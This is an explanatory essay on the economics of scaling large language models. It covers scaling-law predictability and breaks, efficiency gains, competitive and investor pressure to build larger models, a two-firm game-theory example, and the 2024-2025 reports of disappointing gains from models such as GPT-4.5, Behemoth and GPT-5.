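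### Why predictable loss made investment look safer

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, set out the economic argument for scaling. Its authors included Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who had worked on the 2020 scaling laws.

Ganguli and colleagues argued that scaling laws "de-risk" large models by making both the cost and the overall improvement predictable. An ordinary research project, by contrast, may need an unknown amount of money and produce nothing. The developer of a large model can calculate the compute it needs for a target loss. If it also finds a valuable task on which performance improves smoothly as the loss falls, it can estimate the return. It doesn't need to predict which customers will benefit or which products will fail, because its revenue depends on the average across many uses.

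Scaling laws also make development easier to manage. If a large model has a higher loss than the curve predicts, engineers know to look for a bug. If a new design helps small models but the advantage disappears at larger sizes, the developer can drop it before the expensive large training run.

Ganguli and colleagues tried the method on film recommendations. They gave language models a viewer's age, gender, occupation and some past ratings, then asked for the viewer's rating of another film on a scale of one to five. As the models grew, their typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 to 0.94. Predicting each film's average rating gave an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system reached 0.82. Extending the curve suggested that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, which gave developers a reason not to pay for scaling up a model for this task.

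The experiment supports the economic argument only for tasks where someone has already measured a smooth trend. Current models fail completely at many of the tasks that would justify a much larger one, so those tasks have no trend to extend. The argument also assumes that a developer's customers will pay for average improvement. The developer cannot predict from a lower loss how many rivals will offer a similar model. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States announced a burst of similar models.

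### From loss to useful tasks

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that the loss is little help in predicting any particular ability, and they gave three examples. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did so 8% of the time and the full 175-billion-parameter version 80% of the time. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored less than 30% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the full model scored 60%. Google's code-writing models improved little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to solving 13% when their size doubled.

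This is partly because the loss averages over all kinds of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny share of it. A model could go from failing at these sums to mastering them with little change in its average loss. Many tasks also require several correct steps in a row, so a smooth improvement in each step can look like a sudden jump in success at the whole task. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 11% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95% lifts the success rate to about 60%.

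The same arithmetic can also make progress level off. Once a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes the ten-step task 99% of the time, and further improvement can add at most one percentage point. If a developer's customers mainly need that task, its model has reached a capability plateau for them, even if the model's loss keeps falling as predicted.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues called for research into whether a lower loss would keep leading to better performance on relevant tasks. They compared the loss to the economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

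### Breaks outside the fitted range

A power law can also fail to predict the very quantity it was fitted to. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, studied results that follow one power law up to a certain scale and then switch to another. With a single switch, or break, their formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here y is a measure of error, such as loss, and x is whatever the developer is scaling, such as compute. The constant a is the level y approaches at unlimited scale, assuming y keeps falling, and b sets the starting height of the curve. The exponent c₀ sets how quickly y falls before the break, which occurs at scale d. The exponent changes by c₁ at the break, and f controls how gradual that change is.

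When x is far below d, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. If c₁ is positive, progress speeds up. If c₁ equals −c₀, progress stops, and the loss levels off well above the irreducible loss the developer expected.

A sharp break has almost no effect at smaller scales. If f is 0.1 and c₁ is between −1 and 1, the bracketed term changes the result by less than one part in 10,000 at half the scale of the break. Differences between training runs would hide an effect that small. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a different random starting point changed a run's loss by about 0.02.

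Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this with small models learning to add four-digit numbers. Accuracy improved much faster once the training set reached about 415 examples. Even after averaging more than 1,000 runs at each size, they could predict the later results only if they included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the experiment without random variation, they still needed data from 415 examples onwards. They concluded that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the available data.

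Some forecasts are still useful. The same formula predicted larger-scale results more accurately than four alternatives on 69% of image-recognition tasks and 75% of language tasks. But a developer cannot use small experiments to rule out a sharp break in the trend at a scale it has never tried. Such a break could be for better or worse. In the addition example, performance improved faster than the earlier trend suggested.

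Ordinary fitting errors also grow with distance from the fitted data, even if there is no break. *Skaling* (2026) tested the 2022 formula on several collections of training runs. In one, its error was 0.77 within the range of the fitted data and 2.46 far outside it. A newer formula nearly halved the error within the range, to 0.41, but was hardly better far outside it, at 2.32. With a different selection of the runs, the newer formula did much better far outside the range, at 1.57 compared with 9.82. A close fit to past results is therefore a poor guide to which formula will forecast best. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises the usual practice of fitting a single curve because it hides how uncertain the extrapolation is.

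### Efficiency doublings

Scaling laws relate loss to training compute, but developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argued in March 2026 that this difference determines whether scaling can continue. Lu separates "logical compute", the number of operations in a standard version of the model, from the physical resources needed to carry them out:

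energy used = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency can improve through better chips, less precise arithmetic, networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, and software that reduces the time chips sit idle. These improvements lower the cost of reaching a given point on the scaling law without changing the law itself.

Lu writes the law as L = E + K × C^(−κ), where C is logical compute, K is a constant and κ (kappa) sets how fast returns diminish. If a developer splits its compute optimally between model size and data, κ equals αβ/(α + β). The 2022 constants give a κ of about 0.154, so halving the loss above E would take about 6.5 doublings of compute, or roughly 90 times as much. Lu's illustration uses a κ of only 0.063, which would require about 16 doublings, or roughly 60,000 times as much.

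Lu then considers a developer that uses the same physical resources every year while efficiency doubles r times a year. After t years, the share of the original excess loss that remains is

(1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r × ln 2))^(−κ)

The table applies this formula over ten years.

| Efficiency gains | Fall in excess loss, κ = 0.063 | Fall in excess loss, κ = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 31% |
| Doubling every two years | 25% | 50% |
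| Doubling every 16 months | 31% | 59% |

Lu compares these doublings to Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, which helped the chip industry coordinate its investment. Lu cites two estimates as evidence that AI can improve at a similar pace or faster. By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. By the other, the price of running a model with GPT-3.5's score on MMLU fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Neither estimate measures the efficiency of training large language models, and Lu accepts that the two are not directly comparable.

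"Requires" is a little too strong, because the table shows some progress without efficiency gains, and developers can also increase their budgets. But relying on larger budgets alone soon becomes very expensive. With the 2022 constants, a developer that halved its excess loss twice without becoming more efficient would need about 8,000 times its original resources. If efficiency gains slowed, the developer could reach a return plateau even while every new model's loss exactly matched the scaling law's prediction.

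## 2023 and 2024: why competing developers kept paying for larger models

By 2023, a developer could estimate what a larger model would cost and how well it would predict text, but it had no formula for what customers would pay. Developers kept spending more anyway. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. Competition explains much of this spending, because a developer could reasonably expect to lose more by holding back while its rivals built larger models than by building one that disappointed. This was true even if all the developers would have been richer had none of them built larger models.

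### High fixed costs and short leads

Korinek and Vipra treat pretraining as a fixed cost, which stays the same however many customers a developer has, and inference as a low variable cost. Adapting the model to a particular use, such as reading medical records, adds a smaller fixed cost.

Large developers have economies of scale because they can spread the cost of training a model over more customers. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $50 a year to serve each customer. In the first year, the average cost per customer is $1,050 with 1 million customers and $60 with 100 million. The larger developer could charge $70 and make a profit, while the smaller one would lose $980 per customer at that price. There are also economies of scope, because the same pretrained model can correct prose, plan holidays and find errors in code, and each new use helps to pay for the pretraining. In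 practice, the cost of serving customers matters more than this example suggests. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that inference took about two-thirds of the revenue from GPT-5.

A developer can win customers with a better model, but its lead may not last. An earlier draft of the same study, Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, described a market led by GPT-4, in which OpenAI and its partner Microsoft took 69% of spending. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard, where users compare the answers of two models and pick the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into scores, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that one model's answer wins:

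chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

OpenAI had improved its models a good deal in a year and a half, but its nearest rival, Google DeepMind, had almost kept up. OpenAI's best model led the original GPT-4 by 154 points and Google DeepMind's best model by 37, which means users would prefer its answer about 71% of the time over GPT-4's and about 55% of the time over Google DeepMind's.

When products are this similar, customers tend to choose the cheaper one. In the extreme case, which economists call Bertrand competition, firms undercut each other until the price covers only variable costs, leaving nothing to repay fixed costs. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this point. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months.

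A developer can charge more while its model is clearly the best. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and its lead brings in $200 million a month above the cost of serving customers. The developer makes a profit of $600 million if the lead lasts eight months, but loses $400 million if a rival catches up after three. Either way, the extra income stops when the lead ends, and the developer needs another model to restore it. Korinek and Vipra observed that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival had taken first place on the leaderboard, for example after Google DeepMind did so in August 2024.

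### The hope of being one of the survivors

Developers may accept years of thin profits if they expect the market to tip, meaning one or a few firms pull so far ahead that the others give up. Many online platforms developed this way in the 2000s. Several companies lost money for years, most failed, and the survivors earned monopoly profits.

Korinek and Vipra compared AI with those platforms and found similarly large economies of scale and scope. They also expected habit to keep many users with the product they already had. Other advantages looked weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when more people join, and user data helps improve a model but isn't the main source of its quality. They also identified an advantage particular to AI, the "intelligence feedback loop". A developer with the best internal model can use it to write code and do research for the next one, which may widen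 its lead. In late 2024, Google reported that AI was producing more than a quarter of its new code.

Rising costs could also force firms out. If customers pay a total of $9 billion a year above the cost of serving them, the market can support nine developers that each spend $1 billion a year on training. If training costs triple and the market doesn't grow, it can support only three. A developer that expects this has a reason to spend heavily now, because only the survivors will collect the later profits. But the market was also growing, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

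By the end of 2024, the market showed little sign of tipping toward a few developers. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-ranked models, so a latecomer with enough money could still catch up. But the possibility of tipping can drive spending even if it never happens, because a developer that stops building larger models gives up its chance of being one of the survivors.

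### Investors and governments

Developers without another large business have to raise money from investors, who mainly pay for models that don't exist yet. OpenAI's funding round in October 2024 valued the company at $157 billion, more than 50 times the estimated size of the generative AI market in 2023. Announcing that its next model would be only slightly better would have undermined the valuation that was helping to pay for that model. OpenAI also required investors in the round not to fund its rivals, so a competitor that fell behind could find some investors unavailable.

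According to Korinek and Vipra, developers also use access to computing to attract researchers, who want to work on the most advanced models. A developer that stopped buying chips might therefore lose the people most likely to find a cheaper method.

*The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024) describes a "chicken game factor" among large listed companies. Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that fear of missing a great opportunity keeps every big technology company from cutting its AI investment, and that investors mark down the shares of any company that seems to be slowing. Investors may expect a crash and still want to stay invested until the last moment.

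Stock market investors have been less consistent than this, and seem to react badly both to higher AI spending and to proposals to slow development. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 5% of its value the day after it defended its AI spending in July 2024 (Axios, 2024). Its shares fell by more than 6% in July 2026 after it raised its spending plans again. Yet Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) found that investors also became uneasy in September 2026, when industry leaders called for slower development.

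Governments add to the pressure. Martens describes a "China factor", in which the United States and China both regard AI as a decisive military technology and feel unable to leave the race, whatever the cost. A government that believes this may pay for capacity that would never earn a commercial return. Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion in American support for the chip industry, €43 billion in Europe and $47.5 billion in China's latest state-backed fund. This money goes mainly to making chips, but a larger supply would make training cheaper.

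AI executives make the same argument. In December 2025 Amodei said that competition between companies and with "our authoritarian adversaries" created "a lot of pressure to push things", according to Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. He may well believe this, but it also suits a company that wants public support for its expansion.

### Two firms deciding whether to build

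A simple example shows how these pressures can lead careful firms to overspend. Two firms each have a business worth $4 billion. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to spend $3 billion on a much larger model.

If scaling works and only one firm builds the larger model, that firm gains 6 and ends with 4 + 6 − 3 = 7. The other firm loses its customers and ends with 0. If both build, each gains 3, which only covers the cost, so each ends with 4. If there is a capability plateau, the larger model is no better than the old one. A firm that builds it loses the 3 it spent and ends with 1, while a firm that holds back keeps its 4.

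Suppose both firms put the chance of a plateau at 40%. The table shows what one of them can expect.

| Firm's choice | Outcome | If the rival builds | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Scaling works (60%) | 4 | 7 |
| Build | Plateau (40%) | 1 | 1 |
| **Build** | **Expected value** | **2.8** | **4.6** |
| Hold back | Scaling works (60%) | 0 | 4 |
| Hold back | Plateau (40%) | 4 | 4 |
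| **Hold back** | **Expected value** | **1.6** | **4** |

Building has a higher expected value for the firm whether the rival builds (2.8 rather than 1.6) or holds back (4.6 rather than 4), so it is the dominant choice. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and each expects 2.8, although each would have kept 4 if both had held back. A promise to hold back wouldn't solve this unless someone could enforce it, since either firm could raise its expected value to 4.6 by breaking its word.

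To find when building stops being dominant, let p be the chance of a plateau. Building is better in each case when:

rival holds back: 7(1 − p) + p > 4, so p < 1/2

rival builds: 4(1 − p) + p > 4p, so p < 4/7, or about 57%

Building is dominant only while both conditions hold, so it stops being dominant at 50%. Between 50% and 57%, each firm does best by copying the other, so they may both hold back, but they both build if each expects the other to. Above 57%, holding back is dominant.

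In the middle range, one optimistic firm is enough to restart the race. Suppose one firm puts the chance of a plateau at 30% and the other puts it at 55%. The first builds whatever the second does. The second would rather neither of them built, but once it expects the first to build, its best choice is to build too, for an expected payoff of 2.35 instead of 2.2 from holding back.

Bad news may also leave firms' decisions unchanged. If new evidence raised both firms' estimates of the chance of a plateau from 10% to 45%, each firm's expected value would fall from 3.7 to 2.65, and both would still build. Continued spending therefore doesn't show that developers think a plateau is unlikely.

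The result depends on the numbers. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Building is dominant if the chance of a plateau is below |
|---|---|
| Original example | 50% |
| After a plateau, a builder recovers half its cost | 67% |
| A government pays 1 of the 3 | 67% |
| A plateau bankrupts any firm that built | 43% |
| A lone builder gains 4 instead of 6, and two builders gain 2 each | 25% |
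| A firm that holds back loses only 1 of its 4 | 25% |

Whether a firm must follow its rival depends most on how much it is assumed to lose by holding back. If it loses only 1 and the chance of a plateau is 40%, it should hold back when the rival builds, because its expected payoff is 3.4 instead of 2.8. It should still build if the rival holds back. Each firm now wants to do the opposite of the other, which game theorists call a game of chicken. Martens uses that name for the AI race, but a race in which every firm builds looks more like the original example, a prisoner's dilemma.

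The example leaves out customers. Even if scaling is certain to work, two firms that both build end with 4 each, the same as before, while customers get most of the benefit of the better models. The example also lets each firm decide only once whether to build. Real developers can expand in steps and watch one another, which gives them more chances to stop, though they must still order capacity long before they see the results.

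### Under-investing and over-investing

During Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) in July, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the industry would have built too much capacity by the following year. Chief executive Sundar Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said Alphabet could use any excess infrastructure elsewhere in its business for a long time, but that failing to be at the front would do much more harm.

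Sandler also asked whether a shortage of new training data was about to stop models from improving. Pichai made no prediction. He said that regardless of how larger training runs turned out, other optimisations were still improving the models, and much work remained to turn them into useful products. Earlier in the call he had said models were converging on similar basic capabilities. His case for spending therefore did not depend on the scaling laws continuing to hold.

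Fortune (2024) reported that the Nasdaq share index fell by as much as 5% that week as investors began to worry that profits from AI would take longer to arrive.

Pichai's argument was reasonable for Alphabet in 2024. The company was on course to invest about $49 billion in capital projects that year, and it could use spare chips for Search, YouTube and its cloud customers. This matches the row in the table where a builder recovers half its cost. The argument weakens as spending grows, because Search and YouTube can use only so much extra capacity.

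By October 2026 Alphabet planned to invest about $200 billion that year, and its president, Ruth Porat, was still making a similar case. "By the time you need it, it's too late," she said, quoted in Lake (2026), *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*. She said Alphabet was short of capacity and would spend significantly more in 2027. But the company could no longer pay for its expansion from current income alone. Its third-quarter capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

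The same month, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had committed $100 billion or $200 billion to AI infrastructure before anyone could tell him that it would work. When he asked Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whether he was sure, Wang answered that it wasn't clear at all (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*). This is unusually direct evidence that a developer will build without confidence in the result.

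Amodei has worried more about over-investing. In February 2026 he expected AI comparable to "a country of geniuses" within one or two years, but thought the resulting trillions in revenue might take up to five years longer. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that he therefore accepted the risk of not being able to serve every customer. He feared that returns could plateau even if the technology met his expectations.

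The disagreement between Amodei and Pichai partly reflects their companies' positions. Alphabet has a profitable advertising business that could survive a bad investment, while Anthropic depends on selling AI. But Amodei's caution was relative, since he also said that Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to what the largest companies were buying.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in September 2026. Kiplinger quotes him as saying that he was worried about the world's plans to build computing capacity, but not about OpenAI's. The two-firm example shows how these views could both be correct, since each firm's decision makes sense given what its rival will do, yet the total is still too large. However, every executive has an incentive to say that the waste is at other companies.

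### The case for smaller models

In mid-2024, however, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the market was pushing developers towards smaller models rather than larger ones. They said existing models were already capable enough for many products that nobody had built or adopted, often because the models cost too much to run. Cost was a particular problem for software agents, which may call a model tens or hundreds of times to finish one task.

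Developers no longer published the size of their leading models, so Narayanan and Kapoor used price as a rough guide to size. Among recent releases, GPT-4o cost a quarter as much to use as GPT-4 and was at least as capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as the older Claude 3 Opus and outperformed it.

However, a smaller model can need more training compute. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' recheck, a model with 35 billion parameters can match the predicted loss of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, if trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. This takes about 30% more training compute but halves the computation for each token the model later processes. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, the developer recovers the extra compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. Narayanan and Kapoor recognised this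 trade-off and expected training compute to keep growing for a time. Meta, for example, used about 20 times as much compute to train its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as it had used for a similarly sized model in the first Llama series.

They were right about the demand for cheap models. Meta had already begun to release "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026) reports that by October 2026 open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, were taking more and more business from closed models such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, told Shontell that 70% of its usage came from outside China.

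The judgment that building bigger models looked commercially unwise has proved less accurate. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's finance chief named demand for Gemini 3, the company's leading model, as one of the largest contributors to the growth of its cloud business in early 2026. Customers have continued to pay for the best models for some work while using cheaper ones for the rest. Developers can also make small models by compressing large ones, so demand for small models can help justify building large ones.

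Cheap rivals still reduce what a developer can earn from a lead. Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, argued in October 2026 that Chinese open-weight models could turn language models into a commodity. He said the most likely long-term result of the AI boom was "massive capital destruction" in the United States. Porat replied that it was illogical to think a company could not earn a return when it had more demand than it could meet.

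Her reply is incomplete because a shortage shows only that customers want more computing at the current price. That price may not cover the cost of building more, especially if cheaper models later force it down. Alphabet's own results are better evidence for her view, since Google Cloud's operating profit more than tripled to $8.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lake. If Wood is right about prices, a firm that builds alone gains less, as in the fifth row of the table of assumptions. At a 40% chance of a plateau, the firm would no longer build alone, but it would still follow a rival that did.

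### Costs and productivity

Martens doubted that the economy could pay for continued scaling even if models kept improving. Training costs had been rising about 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate training a single model would cost about $60 billion by 2030. He put the cost of the infrastructure needed at $500 billion per company, or $2.5 trillion for five companies. Martens described this total as 7% of world GDP in 2030, but by his own forecasts it is less than 2% of GDP and about 7% of total investment. His extrapolation to 2035 gives 160% of world GDP, which is impossible, so the trend must slow before then.

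He expected the benefits to arrive more gradually. Companies usually have to retrain staff and reorganise work before a new technology makes them more productive, and productivity may fall at first. Estimates of AI's eventual effect also differed widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected a gain of no more than about 0.5% over a decade, while economists at Goldman Sachs expected nearly 10%.

To find out how much productivity growth would be enough, Martens imagined that technology companies, making up 10% of the economy, invest $1 trillion in AI. This raises productivity in the other 90% by 3%, about twice the usual yearly rate, and so adds 2.7% to GDP. If the investors collected half of the gain, they would break even only in an economy of:

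$1 trillion / (0.027 × 0.5) = about $74 trillion

The combined GDP of the advanced economies was about $75 trillion, so Martens considered $1 trillion a credible "choke-point". The calculation is too pessimistic in counting only one year of benefits, since a productivity gain can last for many years. But AI companies may collect far less than half of the gain if competition keeps their prices low.

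Two years later, spending was close to Martens's choke-point. Shontell cites forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would spend more than $720 billion on capital investment in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. The spending had begun to strain even rich companies, as Martens feared, and more of them were borrowing to pay for it. But AI revenue had also risen quickly. Fortune reported that Google's revenue from products built on its generative models grew by nearly 800% in the year to early 2026. Demand was strong, but that revenue started small, and Martens's test requires productivity gains across the whole economy. He had also said that better chips and training methods could postpone a collapse in investment, so the lack of one so far doesn't refute him.

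## Late 2024 and 2025: reports that larger models were disappointing

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 seemed to confirm that a much larger supercomputer would yield a much better model. Developers then raced to build bigger supercomputers (Lockwood, 2026, *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*). In November 2024, three news organisations reported within a week that the next generation of models was disappointing. They relied mostly on unnamed employees and gave no loss figures. Readers could take the reports to mean that scaling had stopped working, that it still worked but cost too much, or that engineers had mishandled particular models.

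### Three reports in one week

The first report concerned Orion, which OpenAI was developing to follow GPT-4. Around 9 November, Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati wrote for The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's underlying models were improving more slowly. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes their main evidence. In May, Sam Altman had told staff he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship model. Employees who later tried it said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, and one said it might be no better at coding. OpenAI declined to comment.

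Orion had also reached GPT-4's level after only 20% of its training, according to *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (Gülen, 2024). *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* puts the figure at a quarter. A scaling law predicts something similar, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Orion then stalled. If the full run used ten times GPT-4's compute, Orion had already used twice as much as GPT-4 by the 20% mark. With DeepMind's 2022 constants, the remaining fivefold increase in compute would remove only about 22% of the remaining reducible loss.

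On 11 November, Reuters added a named source. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "Plateaued" was the reporters' paraphrase, and the words they quoted were less definite: "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." Sutskever gave no measurements. He had left OpenAI earlier that year and founded Safe Superintelligence. The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out that this company had much less money than its rivals, so it stood to gain if people lost faith in expensive scaling. Some coverage went further than Reuters. Futurism, for example, presented the remark as a finding about OpenAI's own recent tests.

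Hu and Tong also cited three unnamed people who described delays and disappointing results at major developers. OpenAI declined to comment, Google and xAI did not respond, and Anthropic had no immediate comment.

Bloomberg extended the claim to three companies on 13 November, in an article that NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. Two people said that Orion had missed OpenAI's target and done badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data. Three people said that Google's next Gemini model was not meeting internal expectations. Two people described difficulties with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, and one of them said the finished model was better than its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

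Google DeepMind replied that it was "pleased with the progress we're seeing on Gemini". Anthropic referred Bloomberg to a podcast in which Dario Amodei said he would bet on scaling laws continuing but wasn't certain. He still planned to release 3.5 Opus but would not give a date. The next day, Altman posted "There is no wall", and an experimental Gemini model topped the public leaderboard based on users' votes.

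Journalists may have spoken to some of the same people, so these reports are not three independent confirmations. But the sources at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were describing different models, and all of them described models that had improved, though by less than their developers hoped.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) compared it with GPT-4o, the company's standard model, and o3-mini, a cheaper model trained to reason at length before answering. Scores are percentages.

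| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5, the larger model, beat GPT-4o on every test but was far more expensive. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) gives its launch price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 and 15 times the GPT-4o prices of $2.50 and $10. For mathematics, o3-mini gave better answers at a much lower price.

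OpenAI was also short of GPUs, the chips that run its models. Altman called GPT-4.5 "giant" and "expensive", and Quartz quotes him saying that OpenAI had to delay access for some subscribers because it was "out of GPUs". Each answer from GPT-4.5 therefore used capacity that could have served many more requests to a smaller model.

In April, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from developers on 14 July, less than five months after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* (2025) explained that the new model matched or outperformed GPT-4.5 on many key capabilities and cost much less. GPT-4.1's input price was $2 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*.

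People drew opposite conclusions from GPT-4.5. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", partly because "nobody cared" about it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called it "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm" in Kantrowitz's interview *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn't Dead* (2025). Chen said the model performed as OpenAI had projected from earlier models, with "the same returns" as before. Both could be right about what they observed, since Lockwood was judging demand for the model and Chen was judging its technical performance.

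### Behemoth and GPT-5

Meta had a more obvious failure. In April 2025 it released two smaller Llama 4 models and promoted a larger one, Behemoth, saying it already beat leading rivals on some tests. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had moved Behemoth's internal release date from April to June and then to autumn or later. Unnamed staff said engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially and doubted it was different enough from earlier models to release. Meta declined to comment, according to Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025). Senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team. Meta later set up a new AI laboratory, which released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*.

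Behemoth used only around 40% more training compute than the largest Llama 3 model, so its delay is little evidence of what a tenfold increase would do, although commentators read it as further evidence of a plateau. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token. Meta gave 30 trillion tokens for its training mixture, so the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, used about 3.6 × 10²⁵.

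OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, disappointed people for different reasons. Before the release, Altman had compared it to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. It replaced the older models in ChatGPT and automatically chose between quick answers and longer reasoning. Altman said that a fault in this switching had made GPT-5 seem much less capable for part of the launch. Many users wanted their old models back. One wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that GPT-5 could not replace GPT-4.5 for writing. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to the new model. These complaints were mostly about style and disruption, and don't show that GPT-5 was less capable.

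GPT-5's name also misled people, because each whole number in the GPT series had conventionally meant a hundredfold increase in compute, according to OpenAI staff quoted by Lockwood. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into training after pretraining. GPT-5's reception is therefore poor evidence about what a hundredfold larger pretraining run would have produced.

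### The shortage of text

The most common explanation for the disappointments was a shortage of data. Under the 2022 scaling law, ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times as much text. In the worked example, the second such step lowered the predicted loss from 1.865 to 1.814. If the developer had no more text and put all the extra compute into parameters, the loss would fall only to 1.834, about 60% of that improvement. The model would also be ten times larger, so it would cost far more to run. Another tenfold increase in compute, used the same way, would lower the loss by 0.014.

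Coverage of Orion, such as The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model*, cited a forecast that developers would use up public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The forecast came from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024), which estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper put the date slightly earlier if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of about 10 trillion tokens, which is much lower partly because it covers only high-quality text.

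Developers can also use the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how much repetition helps. They fitted this formula:

D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

Here U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of times the developer repeats it after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of new text that would have been equally useful.

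| Passes through the text | Value, in units of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Four passes over the same text are almost as good as four times as much new text, but by 40 passes another repetition adds almost nothing. Four passes over 10 trillion high-quality tokens would be worth about 37 trillion new ones. The largest models in these experiments were far smaller than GPT-4.5, so the numbers may not carry over exactly. Even so, they make it unlikely that developers had simply run out of text in 2024. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the stock of text already allows for some repetition, so multiplying it by four would count that repetition twice.

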